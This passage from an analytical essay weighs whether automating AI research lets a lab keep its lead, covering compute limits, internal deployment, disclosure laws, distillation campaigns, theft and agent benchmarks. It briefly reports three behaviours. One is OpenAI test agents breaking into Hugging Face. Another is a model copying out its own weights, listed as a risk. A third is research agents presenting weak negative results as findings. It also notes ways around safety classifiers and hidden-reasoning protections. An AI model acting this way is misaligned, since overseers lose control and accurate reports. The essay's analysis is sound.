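The model leaves out chips, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge, and it assumes that human discoveries never make new discoveries easy for agents. It also treats the range of discoveries an agent can make as fixed between generations, but labs now release models so often that a series of jumps could look like steady acceleration.

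### Ways around the queue

People who expect an intelligence explosion accept that chips will be scarce but think clever researchers can get much more out of them. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that a lab can run smaller experiments that use less compute, and choose them better. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as the answer is clear, and study every result in depth. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If Alder doubles its algorithmic efficiency, it can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips.

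Eth and Davidson still think the compute limit matters. They measure the returns to research as the number of times software performance doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above one. Their best guess from past trends is one to four. But past researchers had ever more compute and could pick the easy improvements at each new scale, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a lab with a fixed supply of chips. That leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

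In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, some AI researchers thought that running experiments better would help only a little, while others thought it could help a great deal. The researchers expected more from improving small experiments, which are often limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code, but were unsure whether many small experiments could replace a large one.

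Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to the sceptics' economic argument. A common estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, unlimited thinking could speed it up only about sixfold. Estimates for other parts of the economy imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

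Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling in AI research. The economic estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands or more. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if its whole staff were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, because firms find new ways of working that make better use of whatever they have plenty of. Fast automated researchers might do this in days or weeks.

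A sceptic can answer that reducing the compute needed for small experiments doesn't help if only near-frontier ones count. Forethought replies that over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This reply is less convincing for a single lab. A lab that increases its spending on each model from $10 million to $1 billion can increase its experiment budget in proportion, and so run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Past progress may have depended on that growth in spending, which a lab with a fixed number of chips would lack.

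Forethought's best guess is that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and one. Limited compute would then hardly slow research early in an intelligence explosion, but could slow it a lot once the amount of thinking had grown about 100,000-fold. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that, without new hardware, better software could in under a year improve AI as much as using at least 100,000 times as much training compute would.

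At the lower end of that range, the lab with the best models would be fastest at first, but a rival with more chips could overtake it later, as Birch does in the table. To stay ahead, Alder would have to use its early speed to get more chips before that happened.

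## What still reaches rivals when the best models stay inside the lab

How long Alder's early speed keeps it ahead depends partly on how much of its work reaches Birch. In the copying model described earlier, Birch settles at most 7.5 months behind, however fast Alder goes. If Alder halved the share of the capability gap that leaks each month, the limit would double to 15 months. The obvious way for Alder to try to reduce the leak is to keep its best model inside the lab.

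Rivals learn from public models, published papers, staff who change jobs, shared suppliers and cloud hosts, leaks, theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters), and the mere knowledge that something works. Keeping the best models inside the lab closes some of these routes almost completely and hardly affects others.

### How long labs keep new models to themselves

Rivals learn most easily from a model once the lab releases it, when they can test it, use it in their own research or train on its outputs. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. More recent delays seem to be shorter, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before it came out in August 2025, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic's staff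 had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April.

Outsiders know few such dates. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of disclosed testing periods, miclchen warns that labs often don't say how long testing lasted, so the known cases may not be typical.

A six-week delay also hides more progress than it used to. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic's capability index rises by more than three points in six weeks, up from less than two before October 2025.

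Rivals did not get Mythos Preview in April either, because Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic thought the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws would help attackers if everyone had it. A week later OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.4 with strong hacking skills, also for vetted users only. *Release tension* argues that labs benefit from staggering releases this way, partly because a model with restricted access is harder to steal.

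In June, about three and a half months after its staff first had Mythos Preview, Anthropic released an updated model to the public. Anthropic (2026) describes two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the second of which is for general use and has extra safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, these include classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation and building cutting-edge AI. Fable 5 refuses flagged requests or passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

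Anthropic can sell a model widely while holding back much of its help with AI research by filtering requests. A rival's engineer could probably get around the filter by splitting a project into coding tasks that look ordinary. The filter still weakens Hanson's objection that a secretive project loses the revenue it needs to grow, because the lab keeps most of its customers and refuses only the requests that would help competitors. Anthropic has also revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, as Delaney and colleagues note.

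### What labs leave out of their publications

Much of the field's early progress appeared in published papers, including the Transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017. Frontier labs now publish much less about their methods. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its architecture and how OpenAI trained it, partly for competitive reasons. By then, Anthropic was also holding back most of its capabilities research.

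This secrecy now extends to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

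METR had seen data on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and the compute each used, as well as forecasts for a future model. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be especially useful to a rival because it would show where extra chips or researchers would help. Mowshowitz wants Congress to ask for the full report, which would inform the government without informing competitors.

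The redactions are some evidence that Anthropic thinks rivals could copy its lead. A lab whose advantage came only from better models and more chips would lose little by explaining its methods. Anthropic may have had other motives, since a company about to sell shares has reasons to keep its internal forecasts private.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has become more secretive. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February risk report, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on, although the risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR saw far more material in the autumn, so there was more to redact.

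Anthropic publishes a lot about risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits its 186-page report from August with revealing a great deal that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Anthropic's publications mostly cover how fast its research is going and what could go wrong, but it holds back the methods a rival would need to go equally fast.

### What keeping the model inside does not stop

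A rival can benefit just from knowing that a method works, because it can then invest in it with less fear of wasting the money. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model without publishing the training recipe. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its own recipe in a paper. DeepSeek may have started before it saw OpenAI's model, but seeing it must at least have made the investment look safer.

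Internal deployment delays this kind of signal because outsiders can't see what a hidden model does, but labs disclose much of it themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic put its speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. METR published a higher estimate in November. Competitors that doubted whether automating research was worth the chips now have an answer, though without the details.

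Staff who change jobs bring rivals more specific knowledge. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Automation changes what a departing researcher can take. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a frontier lab said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, the practice tasks on which future models learn. That was far more than he could have made by himself. If he changed jobs, he could not legally take the environments or the tools, but he would remember which kinds of environment had worked.

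A researcher who leaves an automated lab takes knowledge of a smaller share of its work, but probably a more useful share, because people still make the main decisions and remember them. A rival might need months to act on that knowledge with weak models, or days with good agents.

Shared suppliers matter more when a lab keeps its models inside, because automated researchers need a lot of compute and much of it is rented. Two of the companies that rent compute to Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, also build competing models. A host can see how many chips a tenant uses and when, which gives it some idea of the size of the tenant's training runs, even if the contract and encryption prevent it from seeing the work itself. The public does not know whether any host has used this information. Rivals could not learn about a lab this way if it owned all its data centres, and Google comes closest to that.

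Rivals also hear gossip. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), some of the AI researchers interviewed expected insiders to leak milestones and mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities. Three of the 25 doubted that labs could keep an advantage through secrecy, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other labs make the same discoveries independently. Secrecy affects independent discovery only by letting rivals waste effort on dead ends that a paper might have warned them about.

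### What researchers expect labs to do

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, mostly academics and current or former staff of frontier labs. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer to a narrower question, whether labs would release a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Half of them expected labs to keep such a model internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government.

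The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through personal contacts. They used Claude to sort the answers into categories, and the interviews took place before Anthropic's speed-up.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) had made the same argument in spring 2025. Ten interviewees said that serving customers competes with research for scarce compute. One of them guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research that would otherwise take $1,000,000 in salaries.

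Anthropic's accounts show that it spent less than 19 cents on serving compute per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so $100,000 of compute brought in more than $520,000. If the interviewee's guess is right, the same compute was worth roughly twice as much when used for research. But revenue can buy more chips, while research is valuable only if it leads to a better model. Both numbers are also averages, and the millionth automated researcher is surely worth less than the first. A lab would therefore split its compute between research and sales, as Anthropic does.

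Ten interviewees, however, said that labs need the revenue from releasing their models. A start-up founder pointed out that labs have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and so must show investors growing revenue. Anthropic's compute commitments have since added to that pressure, while Google and Meta could hide a model for longer because they have advertising income. Four people thought customers would find uses for a model that the lab would never find, because it has little expertise outside AI. Seven expected the government to step in, and one of them predicted that the FBI would raid a lab that kept such a model to itself.

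Secrecy may also make hiring harder, because researchers who can't publish or point to a released product have less to show a future employer. Pay in the tens of millions of dollars probably outweighs this for the few people the labs want most.

One interviewee predicted that a lab would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Of the predictions, this looks most like current practice. Fable 5 is a different compromise, in which customers get the large model with some uses blocked. Both approaches let a lab earn money from its best work without giving rivals all of it, so revenue may give labs less reason to release their best models than people assumed in 2025.

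### What disclosure laws reveal

Laws could force labs to disclose what they would rather hide, but rivals will learn little from California's and New York's AI laws, even though both explicitly mention internal use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which has nearly the same text, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

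Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that under both laws a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, so a model that never leaves the lab doesn't need one.

California's AI safety law requires large developers to publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must also describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models. Outsiders can learn about the company's procedures from the framework, but not which models it has.

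The specific information goes to the state in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send officials a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from the public records law, according to a bill digest on Plural Policy, so a competitor can't use that law to request a copy.

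Officials may not learn much either. Developers must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Kwon and Casper add that developers send summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law sets up an independent way to check them. New York will require large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. The laws also don't focus on how far a company has automated its research, as Toner and colleagues observe, so even an accurate summary might not show how far ahead the company is.

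The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a more useful requirement. Companies that sign it must describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But Kwon and Casper explain that this detailed report is due when a company places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, European regulators mainly get a high-level description of its safety process.

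The remaining sources of information are accidents and insiders. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious risks, but the New York law does not. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but the definition is narrow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that SB 53 did not cover the incident. The public found out because the victim was outside the lab.

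Companies may also ignore what the laws do require. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. That may have broken the California law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Stricter rules are coming, but they need not shorten a lab's lead, because auditors could tell a government much more about internal models without telling competitors anything. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence while government bodies gain the power to check it. On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Illinois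 has also passed a frontier AI law, which will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares that law with two others.

### Fewer people with secrets, and one bigger prize

A lab that automates its research might need fewer researchers, which would reduce leaks through departing staff unless each researcher knew correspondingly more. Suppose Alder has 1,000 researchers, and 50 move to rivals each year, each taking one important idea. After automation, Alder needs only 100 researchers, and five leave each year. If each still took one idea, these leaks would fall by 90%. But each remaining researcher now directs work that ten people used to do. If each therefore knows ten important ideas, the five who leave take 50, as many as before. To leak less, Alder also has to limit what each researcher sees, which makes it harder for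 them to direct the work.

Agents also have access to a lab's secrets. Delaney and colleagues explain that AI systems meant to automate research need extensive access to a company's code, training systems and compute. Agents don't resign and join a competitor, but outsiders might trick or hijack one. Delaney and colleagues also list a model copying its own weights out of the lab as a risk. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a lab's agents can get into systems they were never meant to use.

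Theft also becomes more valuable. Someone who steals a paper draft gets one idea, but with the weights of an automated researcher they can run as many copies as their chips allow, remove the safeguards, and automate their own research. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and may be harder, because it can run on fewer machines and fewer people need access to it. But AI companies' current security would probably not stop a determined state.

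Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose 30% of Alder's advances reach rivals each year if it releases its models, ignoring theft. If it keeps them inside, only 10% get out by ordinary routes, but each year there is a 10% chance of a theft that gives a rival everything. On average rivals then get 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%, so secrecy still helps. But for a permanent lead, Alder has to avoid theft until it has done something rivals can't undo. Its chance of avoiding theft is 90% if it needs one year and 0.9⁵, or 59%, if it needs five.

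Most thefts would give a rival only part of what the leading lab has. Stolen weights go out of date, and they do so faster as the leader speeds up. They don't include the data and methods that produced them, and the thief needs enough chips to run them. In the scenario *AI 2027*, theft shortens DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain, but a shortage of chips still leaves DeepCent progressing much more slowly. A thief who also took the lab's code and experiment records would gain much more. Automating a lab makes that easier, because its AI agents need access to all of this material to do their work.

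Most of the risk of model theft comes from states. An American lab that ran a competitor's stolen model would risk ruinous lawsuits and criminal charges, and its own staff might report it. Keeping models inside should therefore protect a lab's lead over other American labs better than its lead over Chinese ones. American rivals would still learn mainly from staff who change jobs, their own independent discoveries, and whatever the leader tells its investors.

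## Whether AI helps followers copy as much as it helps leaders discover

Rivals can study a released model and also use it for their own research. Parker Whitfill, who with Wu estimated how well thinking can replace experiments, has argued that this undermines the idea of a lasting lead. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which does the research for GPT-7, which does the research for GPT-8. A fast follower, a lab that reaches the leader's level soon after it and at lower cost, could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and take the lead. If the research for each generation costs $10 billion, OpenAI has by then spent $20 billion on GPT-7 and GPT-8, while the follower has spent only what OpenAI charges for using GPT-8.

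The follower would probably save less than this. At OpenAI, GPT-8 works with OpenAI's code, data and records of failed experiments, which subscribers don't get. If the follower's best model is at GPT-5's level, GPT-8 has to improve the follower's methods from there. It should get through the missing generations faster than OpenAI did, because it is a better researcher than GPT-6 was, but the follower still needs chips for experiments and training runs. Meanwhile, OpenAI is working on GPT-9 and can run GPT-8 at cost. So the follower can get close cheaply, but to take the lead it needs more chips than OpenAI or a better way of using the same model.

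### Whether a lab can stop rivals from using its models

One reply to Whitfill is that OpenAI could keep GPT-8 to itself, sell a weaker version, limit how much anyone can use it, or forbid rivals to use it for AI research. Whitfill asked whether anyone had shown that a lab could enforce such a ban, legally or technically.

A ban is easiest to enforce against a known competitor. Anthropic has already cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and a large American company that used fake accounts to get around this would risk lawsuits and a scandal.

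A ban is much harder to enforce against companies that hide. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The labs used proxy services that resell Claude through networks of fake accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

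No single company sees all of this traffic. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, a rival can spread its requests for one model across the developer's own service and several cloud providers. The cloud providers promise their customers privacy, and Amazon guarantees that it won't share customers' prompts or the models' answers with the models' developers. Privacy rules also make it hard for developers to warn one another quickly. Anthropic has built software to detect the campaigns, tightened its identity checks and begun sharing technical evidence with other labs, but says that "no company can solve this alone".

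A ban probably works better against rivals who want to use the leader's model as thousands of automated researchers, the use Whitfill has in mind, than against rivals who want training data. Rivals can keep the answers they have collected from Claude after they lose their accounts. But automated researchers are needed every day, and a rival can hardly build its research around accounts that may be closed without warning. It would also have to give the leader's model its own code and plans.

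### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. A rival can do the same with another lab's model without stealing its weights.

CNAS describes several ways a rival can use a stronger model to train a weaker one. The rival can ask the stronger model to invent and solve tasks, which produces new training material, or to write out its reasoning so that the weaker model can be trained to imitate the steps. Many American labs hide their models' reasoning to prevent this, but users can sometimes trick the models into revealing it. Anthropic caught DeepSeek asking Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers.

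The stronger model can also remove errors and duplicates from a rival's data, or grade the weaker model's work during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable grader to judge whether a model has correctly converted a whole codebase to another programming language.

Imitation teaches the weaker model what appears in the stronger one's answers, so it is unlikely to take a follower far past the leader's released model. The limit on grading is less clear, because a model may recognise a good solution it could not have found. Neither method gives the follower the leader's training code, the reasons for its design choices, or its chips. Distillation therefore helps a follower approach the level of the leader's public models, but teaches it much less about how to build the next one. It also saves the follower some compute, because the leader's chips generate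 the data, though Anthropic points out that extraction on this scale still requires advanced chips.

CNAS cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in the imitation stage of training its R1 model. The comparison is misleading for DeepSeek, which accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, or 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens if those exchanges were of average length. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, so Anthropic's evidence is mostly about MiniMax.

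Nobody outside the Chinese labs can say how much this data improved their models. According to CNAS, a clean test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also lack the models and the data. Epoch AI studied publicly available distilled models and found that distillation meaningfully improved their scores on specific tests.

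### The disputes over distillation

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, and Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* notes that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, also raised the issue in January 2025. According to Just Security, OpenAI gave a congressional committee more detail in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used disguised third-party services to get around OpenAI's access restrictions.

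Anthropic published its accusations in the same month, saying it had traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched technical records to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training the model in question. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. A determined follower can therefore start learning from a released model almost at once, so the time it takes to catch up depends mainly on training.

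The American government backed the labs' accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, blamed the campaigns on actors based mostly in China. In July the administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that China said its AI industry had made its progress independently. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that some researchers outside the government were also sceptical. They pointed to a lack of evidence, and some highlighted the model's technical innovations.

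On 8 September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. The next day, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and threatened to retaliate against any sanctions (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

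The American labs want tighter export controls and have a strong incentive to attribute a rival's success to copying. They can see the requests sent to their models but not what the rival did with the answers. The ministry's statement defends distillation as normal more than it denies that the companies distilled American models. The most useful evidence comes from Chinese sources. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own. Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal.

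Chinese labs very probably do distil American models. It is much less certain that their progress depends on it, because a lab that distils may also do good research of its own. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted in March that self-improving models would be the field's main trend for the coming year. MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped train itself.

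### Whether AI agents can reproduce published research

A follower can also copy by reading a paper and rebuilding what it describes. A test called PaperBench measures how well AI agents do this with 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agents must write all the code themselves, and a language model grades their work against rubrics that the papers' authors helped to write. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the best agent in early 2025 scored 21%. On a smaller set of papers that people also tried, the best agent scored 27% and the people scored 41%.

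*AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, gives more recent PaperBench scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 40.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 35.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 31.8%, each on nine or fewer graded attempts. Some companies report far higher scores for their own models. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 63.5% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Alibaba reports 93 for Qwen3.8-Max, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters*. Qwen3.8-Max is unlikely to be more than twice as good at this as GPT-6 Astra, so the companies probably ran the test differently.

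In a newer test, agents reproduced fewer results when they had less of the original work to start from. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The best success rate was 41% when the original authors had released their code, data and trained model, 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when the authors had released no code. People have done better without code. One long-running effort cited in *RECLAIM* reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, though by its own standards of success.

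Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the chip time that Salunkhe and colleagues allowed, so a shortage of chips did not cause the failures. On the papers with the largest allowance, the agents used about 6% of it and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. Their most common mistake was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. None of the four models tested was from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the best current agents would probably do better.

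A follower copying a frontier lab usually has less to work with than any of these agents. It may know only that a rival's model can do something new, with no paper explaining how. The 15% success rate is therefore a better guide to its chances than the 41% rate, though it is still generous.

### Whether agents discover as well as they copy

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of discovery so far. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and further credit for chips. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

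The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same problems.

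Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The people surveyed in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had given each paper a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so two rejections were not very surprising. Stronger models have also come out since July. However, the agents did not lack time or money.

Agents do somewhat better when they can choose an easy question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and finished five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or just below the standard of a workshop, below that of a main conference, and low on novelty. These ratings may be too high, because AI reviewers can be lenient. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a set of machine-written papers that AI reviewers scored 6.1 out of 10 on average and people scored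 3.8.

Agents make discoveries when they have a clear number to improve. They beat the two human researchers on Anthropic's weak-supervision problem, and in *MLE Agents* (2026) they found more than a dozen improvements to a large recommendation system. Returns diminished within each campaign, and to keep up the pace the agents needed new kinds of ideas to try, not just more attempts. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model predicts this pattern.

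AI currently helps more with the engineering in research than with the judgement, and followers need less judgement than leaders do. In an invented example, the leading lab, Alder, needs 100 days to find a new method, 30 for choosing ideas and interpreting results and 70 for writing and running experiments. Birch, a follower that knows the method works, needs 5 days for judgement and 35 for experiments, or 40 in all.

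| What AI speeds up | Alder discovers | Birch copies | Birch's time as a share of Alder's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 days | 40 days | 40% |
| Experiments, tenfold at both labs | 37 days | 8.5 days | 23% |
| Experiments and judgement, tenfold at both labs | 10 days | 4 days | 40% |
| Experiments, tenfold at Alder and twofold at Birch | 37 days | 22.5 days | 61% |

If both labs have equally good AI and it speeds up only the experiments, automation helps Birch more than Alder. This advantage disappears once AI is as good at judgement as at engineering. It also disappears if Birch has much weaker AI, so it matters a lot whether Birch can use Alder's models. The example leaves out time spent waiting for chips, which would slow both labs.

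### How long leads have lasted

Among the top three American labs, first place changes hands within weeks. In early 2026, FutureSearch called Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "effectively tied" on model quality. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, available only to selected users, took first place on the index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, led the index by 17 November, with OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked third overall but was about as good as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task.

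These changes depend partly on release dates. If three labs improve at the same speed and take turns releasing models, the lab with the latest release will tend to rank first. The rankings are good evidence that the three labs are close, but not that one lab's internal models overtook another's in any given week.

Chinese labs lag by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, and the gap between individual models seems similar. On 30 September, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry reports. That was just under six months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, and about seven months after its staff started using an early version.

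Open-weight models lag by about as much, because the strongest of them come from Chinese companies. On 3 August, Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max and said it would release the weights the following week. In Alibaba's own tests, the model scored close to or above Claude Fable 5 in many categories. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on sale eight weeks earlier, but by the time Qwen3.8-Max launched, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Fable 5's predecessor for more than five months. Qwen3.8-Max came fifth in Text Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, which suggests that it was close to the best models but not level with them.

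The open-weight lag limits how much the leading labs can gain by withholding their models. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model as an automated researcher, distil it or modify it, and no lab can later cut off access. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model.

### What a benchmark lag can hide

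A follower can stay the same number of months behind a leader while the gap in capability grows. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, seven months of progress adds about 17 points on the company's index, up from about nine before October 2025.

A follower may also be close on some skills and far behind on others. CNAS reports that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of science, mathematics and coding than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation might explain this if technical skills are easier to extract, but Chinese labs may instead have put their limited resources into skills that customers pay for. AI research is the skill that matters most here. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind Fable 5 on Prime Intellect's speedrun test, so general benchmarks may understate the leaders' advantage in automating research.

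A benchmark also doesn't measure how much the follower relies on the leader. Suppose Birch stays seven months behind Alder for two years. If Birch does its own research, it will keep improving even if Alder stops releasing models, but if it relies mainly on Alder's outputs, its progress will slow soon after they stop. Some people in China worry about this kind of reliance. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

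### Weeks behind or a year behind

Whitfill's argument is strongest for a follower that is far behind, because the leader's public model is then much better than its own. If Alder keeps each new model internal for three and a half months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the model it sells is that far behind the one its own researchers use. A follower six weeks behind already has a better model than the one Alder sells, so it gains little from renting or distilling it. The follower has to make its own discoveries, and whether it keeps up depends mostly on its chips and how well it uses its own AI.

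A follower that is a year behind could rent a research assistant eight and a half months ahead of any it could build. If Alder bans it, it can still run an open-weight model that trails the frontier by perhaps seven months, which is five months ahead of its own. In either case its research can go much faster than its own models would allow, provided it has the chips to use the results. Going beyond the models it learns from will be harder, so it may catch up quickly at first and then stall a few months behind the leader.

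Alder could make copying harder for this follower by keeping its best models internal for longer, but that would work only if other leading labs did the same. As long as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are weeks apart, a follower that loses access to one lab's model can use another's, and the lab that withholds its model gives up revenue for little gain. If one lab pulled a year ahead of everyone else, its rivals would have no close substitute for its models, so withholding them would deprive every follower of the best automated researchers while the leader kept using them.

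## What being first would be worth

A research lead is valuable to a lab only once the lab turns it into something else. The lab could earn unusually high profits until rivals catch up, gain control of a market and keep it after losing its technical lead, or obtain a decisive strategic advantage. These outcomes require leads of very different sizes and lengths, and people who argue about whether a lead would last often don't say which outcome they mean.

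### Profit while the lead lasts

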